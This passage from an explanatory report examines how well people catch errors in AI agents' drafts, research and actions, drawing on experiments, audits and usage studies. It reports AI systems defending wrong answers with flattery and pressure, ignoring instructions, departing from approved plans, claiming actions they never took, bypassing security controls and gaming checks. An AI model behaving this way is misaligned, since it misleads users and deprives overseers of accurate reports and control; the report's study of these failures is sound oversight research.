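The reviewer's skill matters in every row. Only someone who knows the medicine will notice that its name is wrong, and a layperson could spend an hour comparing the child's symptoms with the reply without thinking of diabetes.

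Reviewers often miss even the errors in the first two rows. At least 13 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the misspelt medicine, although they could have noticed it from the draft alone. More time or attention could help reviewers catch such errors, and software can easily find some of them, such as a total that does not add up.

Reading a draft more carefully helps less when the fact needed to catch the mistake isn't in the draft. A doctor who last read the vaccination guidance a year ago can study an outdated reply for ten minutes and still agree with it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had the same difficulty with hidden defects. In the invoice job, the clerk must therefore check the bank details against a source the agent did not supply.

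Omissions are especially hard to catch because the draft contains nothing wrong to mark. To notice that the reply about the stomach bug should have mentioned diabetes, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what a good answer would contain.

### Asking the AI to defend its draft

A reviewer who doubts a draft may ask the AI whether the draft is right. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants analysed an invented company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 people.

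When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to argue for it more strongly, a behaviour the researchers call persuasion bombing. It first added statistics and other material to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be open, but kept the conclusion. Under further pressure, it combined claims about its credibility, more logical argument and appeals to partnership, often using the word "we".

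Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. The 72 may be the members of a larger group who tried to check the model's answers, as Walsh describes them.

Walsh describes how the model argued but does not report how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of it. A good colleague would defend a correct answer with more evidence, but GPT-4 defended its wrong answers too, so a consultant could not tell from the strength of the defence whether the answer was right. Newer models may concede more readily, but a model that concedes whenever someone objects is no better as a check.

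If the finance manager suspects that an account number is wrong, they can find out in a minute by opening the supplier's file. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" will produce more text from the same source. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, asking the model for neutral answers, training staff to recognise persuasive tactics, and using other AI systems as critics. Checking outside the chat seems the most dependable, since an AI critic may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft.

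### How far the experiments resemble daily work

All three studies put people in invented situations. The two that measured detection differ from ordinary work in some ways that could make detection worse and in others that could make it better. Detection may be better at work because a finance manager reviewing her own department's budget, for example, knows last year's figures and can call the person who supplied them. She will also have to explain a bad budget to her director, whereas the participants in the experiment risked only a few tickets.

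Other differences suggest that reviewers may do worse in real work than in these experiments. Planted errors are far more common than most real ones. Four of the doctors' 18 drafts (22 per cent) were faulty, compared with eight of the 400 memos (2 per cent) in the invoice example. If attention falls as drafts become more reliable, as Biro and colleagues suspect, someone who sees only one bad memo in 50 may miss a larger share of the errors. The sessions were also too short to show approval fatigue, which builds up over months.

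Time pressure is harder to compare. The managers had an average of four minutes for each of their five documents. At that pace, reviewing 400 memos would take almost 27 hours. A manager who spends three hours on them has 27 seconds for each, though a memo is shorter than a budget.

Doctors at work can also ignore the draft, which the simulation gave them little reason to do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used only 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Better instructions to the AI raised the share used from 12 to 20 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers trials in real clinics, where doctors likewise used few drafts and edited nearly all of those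 they used.

Part of the reason is that the drafts were often poor. A Dartmouth study used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI replies with what doctors would write (reported in Shryock, *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*). The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

Low use limits the harm from faulty drafts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. If doctors use 19.4 per cent of drafts regardless of quality and miss two thirds of the errors in those, between one and two faulty replies reach patients. If every doctor had to start from the draft, as in the simulation, between six and seven would. But the share of drafts used doesn't measure safety, because doctors may reject drafts for their length or tone and still send one that overlooks a blood clot. Doctors will also probably use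 more drafts as the drafts improve.

### Ways to make a review better

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a named human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and making sure that requests for another reviewer add to careful checking instead of replacing it. These precautions are sensible, but the experiment did not test them. Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that companies can still put AI on the organisation chart if they define its role clearly.

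In the experiment, calling the AI a tool raised the error detection rate by about 7 percentage points in organisations that already list AI agents as staff, and had no detectable effect in others. Changing the label takes no extra work, but managers in the first group who read the tool label still missed 63 per cent of the errors, so most of the missed errors have other causes.

Adding a second reviewer could catch more errors but would cost more. Two people who each catch 41 per cent of errors would together catch 65 per cent if their misses were independent, and about 59 per cent with the correlation of 0.25 used earlier. Giving the second person different information would be better. For example, one clerk could read the memo while another checks the bank details without seeing the memo.

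Checklists should be most useful for errors that a specific comparison would reveal. An item such as "Copy the last four digits of the account number from the supplier's file" makes the clerk open the file, whereas "Check the memo carefully" adds nothing to what the clerk was already trying to do. For the doctors, one item could have been to list any urgent symptoms in the patient's message before reading the draft. People may tick off the items on a long checklist without doing the checks, so it should probably cover only the few most serious errors.

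An AI can also mark the passages it is least certain about, which saves the reviewer time if those are the passages most likely to be wrong. If the AI is confident about a passage that is wrong, the marks draw the reviewer's attention away from the error. Marking also doesn't help with omissions, since the draft has no sentence to mark.

Smaller batches give the reviewer more time for each item only if someone reduces the total or spreads it over more people. Splitting 400 memos into 20 batches of 20 still leaves 400 to read. A manager with three hours could pick 45 memos with the largest amounts, new suppliers or changed bank details, and spend four minutes on each. The one-day hold and the cap would then protect against mistakes in small payments to known suppliers.

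A company can also plant errors to measure its own detection rate. The manager slips some faulty memos in among the real ones and counts how many the clerk returns. The company can then correct for the errors missing from its records. If the clerk finds only 60 per cent of the planted errors, dividing the 4.8 per cent in the earlier log by 0.6 gives the true error rate of 8 per cent. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, or the result will be misleading. The payment system must also block every planted memo, in case the clerk approves it.

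These tests need a fairly large number of planted errors. If a clerk finds 12 of 30, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 58 per cent. If a checklist really raises detection from 40 to 60 per cent, the company would need about 95 planted errors with the checklist and another 95 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the improvement. At ten a month, that would take about a year and a half. A large company could pool results from many clerks, but a small one will notice only very large improvements.

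## Experiments on AI research for human decisions

The benefit of leaving a decision to a person depends on how often people decide well despite wrong information and how often they reject correct advice.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Writers often cite an early experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, as proof that good AI makes people careless. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had measured it, so every decision was either right or wrong. Three groups received recommendations from algorithms that were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent and more than 99 per cent of the time respectively, and the recruiters knew roughly how accurate theirs was. A fourth group received no recommendations.

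The table covers the last 32 applications of the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figure for each algorithm is the average for recruiters working alone plus the algorithm's estimated effect.

| Algorithm | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 19 |

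Recruiters with the 85 per cent algorithm spent less time than those with the weaker one, but about as much as recruiters with no algorithm, so the weaker algorithm seems to have made people look harder. Its users' one-point lead in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better only on a score that also counts how confident the recruiters were, and that result is borderline (p ≈ 0.05). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He adds that the instructions used different words to praise the two algorithms, so the recruiters may have reacted to the wording.

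Dell'Acqua's explanation resembles Huang and colleagues' argument that people check less as AI improves, which can make the result worse. But his model assumes that effort always produces the right answer, whereas the real recruiters got only 72 per cent right on their own.

A bigger problem, according to Collins, is that the 85 per cent accurate algorithm would have done much better without the recruiters. They followed it on about 74 applications in 100 and got 74 per cent correct, so they must have rejected roughly 18 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. Even recruiters with the almost perfect algorithm overruled it about 15 per cent of the time.

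For a yes-or-no decision, the arithmetic is

accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

where a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects, and c is the share of its wrong ones that the person rejects. The person improves on the AI only if c is more than a/(1 − a) times r. With an 85 per cent algorithm, people must be 5.7 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and these recruiters were about 2.4 times as likely. With a 95 per cent algorithm, the required ratio is 19.

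This formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If paying a forged invoice costs $50,000 and delaying a genuine one leads only to a phone call, a manager who often objects wrongly may still be worth having.

### Consultants and a misleading case

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. On ordinary consulting tasks, the AI users worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose one business case because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. The spreadsheet in this case pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without AI.

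The consultants had all the evidence, did this kind of work for a living and made the final recommendation themselves, but this was not enough to protect them. The size of the effect is out of date, since a current model might well notice the details in the interview notes. But the general problem remains, because the leading models in Epoch AI's November tests still missed the most important findings in their own research.

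Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even though the AI was less accurate on them.

### Why a person with AI can do worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of many such experiments. The published version covers 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, people working with AI did better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A company that compares its managers only with their own earlier performance will therefore see an improvement, and may not realise that the AI or the manager alone would sometimes have done better.

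When people were better than the AI at a task, combining them beat either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. This supports leaving a decision to someone who would make it well without the AI, but gives little support to requiring approval from someone who would not.

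Human-AI combinations showed performance losses in decision tasks and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. In most decisions, the person can only accept or reject a single verdict, so a bad judgement about when to trust the AI affects the whole result. Someone writing a report can keep the AI's good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones. But only a small minority of the experiments involved creating anything, and all of them date from before the current models.

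*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how professional radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's predictions. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. The paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

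A finance manager can make the same mistake. If the manager and the agent both believe a supplier's excuse because they read the same email from the supplier, their agreement is little evidence that the excuse is true. Calling the warehouse would give the manager more evidence, as the clinical history did for the radiologists.

People and AI can do well together when they judge separately and someone combines their judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. Nobody in such a group has to decide when to trust the AI, which is where the recruiters and the radiologists went wrong.

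### Adopting an answer without working it out

In the experiments so far, it is hard to tell whether people considered the AI's answer and found it convincing or accepted it without thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call accepting it without thinking "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments in which 1,372 people answered seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

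In the first experiment, the 359 participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the AI raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the information it gave them was wrong.

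The 80 per cent figure overstates how much the AI changed people's minds. People without AI also got more than half of their answers wrong, and many participants would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. If the AI affected answers only when people consulted it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations in which the AI was wrong. That is still a large effect for puzzles that people could have solved with a little arithmetic.

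Access to the AI could still be worthwhile on average. On the table's figures, and assuming people would behave the same way with a more reliable assistant, access raises the share of correct answers as long as the AI is right more than 36 per cent of the time. Most current models would easily exceed that accuracy on most office work. The experiment is therefore not an argument against using AI for research, but it does show that the person in charge is a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

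In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether they had been right, though managers rarely get such quick feedback. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants. But they still got only 46 per cent of puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64 per cent when they worked without it.

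*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The researchers used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a mostly reliable assistant. If the effect carries over to work, it matters for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to pay a disputed bill, where "I don't know yet" is often the safest answer.

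### False statements, unsupported claims and omissions

The number of mistakes a decision-maker has to catch depends on the quality of the research. These mistakes include false statements, which are wrong whatever their source; unsupported claims, which cite a real source that does not back them up; and omissions of information that would have changed the decision.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), an early benchmark of AI legal research, Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search collections of real legal documents. Depending on the tool, between 17 and 33 per cent of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

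Newer audits suggest that invented sources like those found in court filings are now much less common than real sources that don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 14 models research 130 questions on the web, then compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by agents answering biomedical questions.

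| Audit | Sources that could not be found or opened | Claims or citations without support |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues, leading models | 0–6% | 23–61% |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 0.7% | 15.9% of the citations that exist |

A manager who checks that a few links work will learn almost nothing about whether the research is sound. Glancing at the pages would not help much either, and the manager has to find the sentence that supports each claim, because at least four in five of the leading models' citations in Onweller and colleagues' audit led to a page on the right topic.

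The true rates are uncertain. Onweller and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether sources supported the claims citing them, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgements. Their method also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so some failures may be sentences that the agent never meant to attribute to that source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports another evaluation with far better results, in which 78 per cent of citations by OpenAI's research agent and 94 per cent of those by Claude with search were supported. The models in the audits are also no longer the newest.

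When Onweller and colleagues let an agent make up to 150 searches and other tool calls instead of 2, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they combine too many sources. A manager who asks for "thorough" research may therefore get a longer report that is less accurate and harder to check. Asking several narrow questions, each with a few sources, would probably work better.

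Omissions are harder to measure because someone has to know what the research should have included. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared the literature that experts and three AI systems from mid-2025 selected in separate searches for eight research projects. Fewer than 6 per cent of the papers appeared in both the experts' and the AI's selections. ChatGPT's research agent missed roughly nine in ten papers the experts chose.

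That figure exaggerates the gap, because a paper counted as a match only if the expert and the AI also put it in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". About a third of the papers in the combined lists were relevant ones that the AI found and the experts missed. Still, an expert who read only the AI's list could not have seen what was missing from it. Newer models have improved at giving accurate references. In the 2025 lists, 3 per cent of references were invented and 64 per cent had a wrong detail such as the year or the link, while a test of ChatGPT Pro 5.5 on one of the projects found neither fault.

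A second AI may not notice an omission either. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Using several AI reviewers helps catch other kinds of error, though Litvak did not measure how many false alarms they raised.

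To catch omissions, the manager needs to get the list of what should be included from somewhere other than the agent. For example, a clerk can check the emails in a summary against the mailbox.

### Facts that the AI finds but does not use

An agent can also report a fact correctly and then recommend something that ignores it. Liu and Liu (2026) tested this with company filings in a preliminary draft, *Reading Is Not Using*. They inserted a risk, such as a large settlement payment, into filings of 12 US companies and asked AI models whether to sell the shares. Then they surrounded the risk with more and more unrelated text, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

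In the short version, the risk raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, it had no more effect than inserting neutral text. But when Liu and Liu asked about the risk directly, the model could state the facts for all 12 companies, even in the full-length version. The same thing happened with 20 real annual reports. With more capable models, the problem appeared only in longer documents.

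A manager who asks the agent "Did you see the clause on late delivery?" and gets a correct answer still doesn't know whether the agent took the clause into account in its recommendation. A better test is to remove the clause from a copy of the file, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changes.

Giving the model more time to reason did not solve the problem, and having it summarise the filing in chunks made things worse because the summaries dropped the risk. Restating the relevant facts in a structured form just before asking for the judgement, with the full filing still available, did work. The risk then moved the probability by 8.5 points even in the longest documents. For the invoice job, the agent could fill in a short table with the agreed price, the quantity delivered, the condition of the goods and any promises made by either side before making a recommendation.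 The manager could also skip the recommendation and decide from the table.

### Who judges first

A manager can form an opinion before or after reading the agent's. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on 278 people choosing products for a friend. Participants read an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order, and rated the product after each. The AI summary had more influence when people read it first, and could not change an opinion they had already formed from the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and could change an opinion people had formed from the summary.

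Participants said they found the reviews more helpful than the summaries, but often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. A manager who says "I only use the summary for orientation" may also be underestimating its effect. Misjudging a product had little consequence in the experiment, and participants were not buying anything, so the size of the effect at work is unknown. Still, the direction of the effect is a reason to read the order and the supplier's emails before the agent's summary.

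*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarises earlier research on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for instance by withholding the advice until they have given their own answer. Such interfaces reduce overreliance but are less convenient and less pleasant to use. Explanations from the AI can make people rely on it more without making their decisions more accurate.

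Committing to a view before getting advice does not guarantee independence, and its effect is hard to isolate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who could win £97 decided how much of it to give to charity. Some stated a preference and then discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave, compared with a group that received none. Stating a preference first may have made people harder to sway, but this cannot be tested here because everyone who received advice had done so. People may also defer less on a question of values, such as how much to give, than on a question of fact.

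Judging a dispute before reading the agent's summary takes up time that the research was supposed to save. A manager who spends ten minutes doing this for each of 20 disputed invoices a month needs an extra three hours and 20 minutes. That may be reasonable for disputes over large sums or with a supplier the company can't replace. For the rest, the manager could read only the order and the supplier's latest email, write a one-line verdict, and look further only if the agent disagrees.

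### Options, contrary evidence and a second source

The agent could also give the manager two or three options, with the strongest evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. A manager given one recommendation is likely to just say yes or no, and people working with AI tend to do worst at that kind of decision. Having several options makes it harder to adopt an answer without thinking. But the agent still chooses the options and may leave out the best one, so the manager should write down at least one option before seeing the agent's list.

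Contrary evidence is useful only if the agent has looked for it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models the same search results in different orders. Putting a document that supported the wrong answer at the top made nine of the models 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When the researchers supplied all the documents in full at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models.

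When the misleading document came first and Claude Opus 5 did not open the document supporting the right answer, it adopted the wrong answer in 43 per cent of trials. It never did so in the 58 trials in which it opened the supporting document. The model chose which documents to open, so the trials may have differed in other ways. Even so, "Open the supplier's reply and our own delivery record before you answer" is a better instruction than "Consider both sides", and users can check the agent's activity log to see whether it complied.

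The person can also check a second source. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reading the original reviews could undo the summary's influence, so checking may still help managers who have already read the agent's version. The second source has to be independent of the first. A second agent that reads the same incomplete file will probably leave out the same email, but the warehouse supervisor knows whether the boxes arrived wet.

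### When the person really decides

A manager is a safeguard against an AI agent's mistakes only if the manager often decides correctly despite a wrong recommendation. A company can test this with old payment disputes that the manager has not seen. For each dispute, someone prepares two versions of the agent's research with the same documents attached, one recommending payment and the other refusal, and gives the manager one of them at random. Suppose the manager pays in 85 per cent of the cases where the research recommended payment and in 25 per cent of those where it recommended refusal. The recommendation then changes the decision in about 60 per cent of cases, so the agent is in effect making most of the decisions. With 20 disputes in each group, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish heavy influence from almost none.

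It is acceptable for an agent to heavily influence a manager's decisions if the agent is usually right and its mistakes cost little. For a $40 dispute over a delivery charge, the company might as well let the agent decide within a limit, because asking a manager to approve such decisions takes the manager's time and mainly creates someone to blame.

For more important decisions, the manager needs a source of information other than the agent, enough skill to decide without the agent, time to look at the documents, and the freedom to postpone the decision. If the manager has to choose "pay" or "refuse" in the accounting system by five o'clock and the only document on the screen is the agent's summary, even an excellent manager will usually follow the agent's recommendation. A third button that holds the disputed amount and asks the supplier for evidence would let the manager act on a doubt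 before knowing whether the agent is wrong.

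## What people delegate at work, and how they check it

People at work choose what to delegate and how carefully to check the result, whereas in the experiments researchers chose the task and decided what each participant could see. Surveys, interviews and usage records describe these choices at work, though much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the agents in question.

### What engineers hand over and what they keep

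In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in 59 per cent of their daily work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 per cent of their work to it. For the rest, they worked alongside Claude and checked its output as they went. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to include a light check, so the 20 per cent figure is not a measure of how much work is safe to leave unchecked.

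The engineers mostly delegated tasks that were self-contained, dull or easy to check, or whose quality mattered little, such as throwaway code. One recommended Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which roughly matches the theory of checking effort. They kept high-level design and decisions that required knowledge of the organisation. Some also kept very small tasks, because explaining a ten-minute job to an agent can take as long as doing it. A finance manager following the same pattern would delegate matching invoices to orders but personally handle a dispute with the only supplier of a vital part.

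Some engineers also delegated tasks they knew little about, as long as the tasks seemed simple. One let Claude handle infrastructure problems because they did not know Git or Linux well. This habit is harder to defend, because someone who doesn't know a subject is badly placed to judge whether a task in it is simple or whether the answer is right. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior, and only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. Other engineers used Claude only where they could follow everything it did.

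Many users described trusting Claude with harder work over time. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now on the daily commute, following it without question. Hospital trainees also gain responsibility gradually, but a supervisor decides when they may work alone. With Claude, nobody makes that decision, and the user's habits change a little each week. The comparison with maps also understates the risk, because a driver discovers a wrong turn within minutes, while a hidden fault in a program or a payment may take months to appear.

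The models in that study, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are several generations old, and the engineers said that what they delegated was already changing. In the six months before the survey, the number of actions Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20. The engineers' reasons for delegating will probably remain accurate for longer than the 20 per cent figure.

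### When somebody else has to check

The engineers mostly checked work they had requested themselves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that someone other than the person who requested the work often checks it.

The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) recounts several of the interviews. Staff at one company spoke of "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that a heavy user sends to the IT team, or an AI-written email to the whole company. The sender may spend a few seconds on one, and each recipient may then spend more than ten minutes working out what the sender wants. If 50 people each spend 12 minutes on such an email, it takes up ten hours of staff time. The recipients are also less able than the sender to check it, because they do not know what the AI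 was told or which files it used. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts were based on outdated assumptions.

Staff who had never programmed before now build software with AI. A quality inspector at a chemical plant made a program that monitors filtration rates, and some of these new programmers didn't know they were using Python until Claude told them. They can notice when a reading looks implausible but can't tell whether the program calculates it correctly. Somebody also has to maintain the program. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but dropped the idea after adding up the costs.

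Managers may not know that a task has gone to an AI. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55 per cent raised the company's output and 7 per cent benefited employees directly, so employees have little reason to reveal a method that saves them time. One executive found that staff would not say how many hours AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Managers cannot set a damage limit on a task if they don't know an AI is doing it. If a clerk has quietly given the invoices to an agent, the manager who reviews the clerk's memos wrongly assumes that the clerk read the invoices. Managers might find out most easily by letting staff keep some of the time they save.

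Anthropic chose the companies for their variety (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*), so the interviews cannot show how common these practices are. All 58 companies use Claude, so the sample leaves out those that tried agents and abandoned them.

### The failures users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts dated January 2025 to June 2026 from eight Reddit communities. They used an AI model to find posts in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, leaving out cases in which the agent could not solve the problem. The model identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

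The most common complaint, at 15 per cent of the failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. That wastes money, but a limit on time or spending can contain it fairly easily. The next three are harder for a manager to deal with because each undermines a familiar way of controlling work. Agents ignored explicit instructions (13 per cent), departed from an agreed or expected course (12 per cent) and reported actions they had not taken (10 per cent). One user found that one of 15 files lacked a working update, although the agent had reported otherwise. Another approved a plan, but the agent did something else without saying so.

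In the invoice job, a manager might approve a plan to pay only invoices that match an order, and later read the agent's report that it followed the plan. If the agent can depart from the plan and also misreport what it did, the approval and the report prove very little. The manager could settle the question with the bank's own list of payments, because the agent did not write it.

Agents also misjudged when to ask permission. Users reported 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking and 81 of an agent asking when it should have carried on. But users are probably more likely to report an unwanted deletion than an unnecessary question, so asking too often may well be the more common mistake.

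### Severe failures that are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 types of failure and rated how serious each type was and how easy it would be to notice. The types they rated as more serious were also the ones they rated as harder to notice.

An average detection rate gives every error equal weight, so it can overstate how much loss a review prevents when expensive errors are harder to catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in a year. Ninety would cost $100 each if missed, and a clerk catches 70 per cent of them. The other ten would cost $4,000 each, and the clerk catches 20 per cent of those. The clerk catches 65 per cent of the errors overall, but the missed ones cost $34,700 out of a possible $49,000, so the review prevents only 29 per cent of the loss. If large and small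 errors were equally easy to catch, the missed errors would cost about $17,000 at the same detection rate.

A company that tests its clerks by planting errors should therefore include some that are expensive and well hidden, and score those separately. It should also be wary of taking reassurance from the number of mistakes people find, because most of those may be inexpensive.

The survey measured opinions and did not test whether participants would miss the failures they called hard to notice. The two ratings may also be less independent than they look, since the chance that a failure could go unseen for months may be part of why a person rates it as serious. Still, the pattern is plausible, because flattery is visible in the agent's reply, while a bypassed security control is recorded in a log that few people open.

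Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it could happen. Experiencing a failure once may teach people to recognise it, in which case showing clerks examples of past mistakes should help. Or perhaps only people who find such failures easy to notice know they have had them. The survey results fit both explanations, but the training is still worth trying because it would cost a company little.

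### What the Reddit posts cannot show

Of the 163,487 posts, 4,367 (2.7 per cent) describe a failure. This percentage doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the posters gave to agents, and people seldom write about tasks that went smoothly. The AI model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

Even the ranking of the failures is unreliable, as the survey showed.

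| Type of failure | Share of the failures on Reddit | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| More confidence than the evidence justifies | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check without achieving its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
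| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 types of failure, how often people reported a failure on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced it. Participants' unprompted memories were also a poor guide to how common each failure was. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned flattery, though 81 per cent of those later asked about it had experienced it.

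The figures in the right-hand column are also uncertain. With four out of 17, the true share of users could be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent. People also cannot report what they never noticed. If agents had gamed a check for half of all users and a third of those users had found out, about 17 per cent would report it. The failures at the bottom of the table are therefore the most likely to be undercounted.

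The posts are also no basis for ranking products. A community devoted to Claude supplied 28 per cent of the posts and 46 per cent of those describing a failure, while one for people who run models on their own computers supplied 30 per cent of the posts and 13 per cent of those describing a failure. The first group may simply delegate more. The posts do show ways an assignment can go wrong, and a manager can ask who would notice each one.

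### More output than anyone can read

Usage records don't depend on people's memory because software logs what happened. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines such logs with employment records, surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were doing six hours of work for every hour an employee worked.

The ratio depends on how the hours are counted. According to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the agents' hours include those of any sub-agents and leave out waits of more than 30 minutes, while the human hours are the number of employees times 40 a week. If employees actually work 60 hours, the ratio is four to one. An agent's hour also doesn't equal a fixed amount of human work. The ratio does indicate how much activity each person nominally supervises.

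Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. They assumed that a token is 0.75 words and that a person reads 250 words a minute, so

hours of reading = tokens × 0.75 / (250 × 60)

or one hour for every 20,000 tokens. The table uses the departmental figures that Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, takes from the study. Its last column assumes that an employee sets aside ten hours a week for reading.

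| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of it read in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

At 250 words a minute, an engineer would need two and a half weeks without sleep to read what the agents produce in a week. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of it is intermediate work that a test or a final result makes irrelevant. But the estimate is too low for the parts that need checking, because comparing each figure in a memo with its source is much slower than reading.

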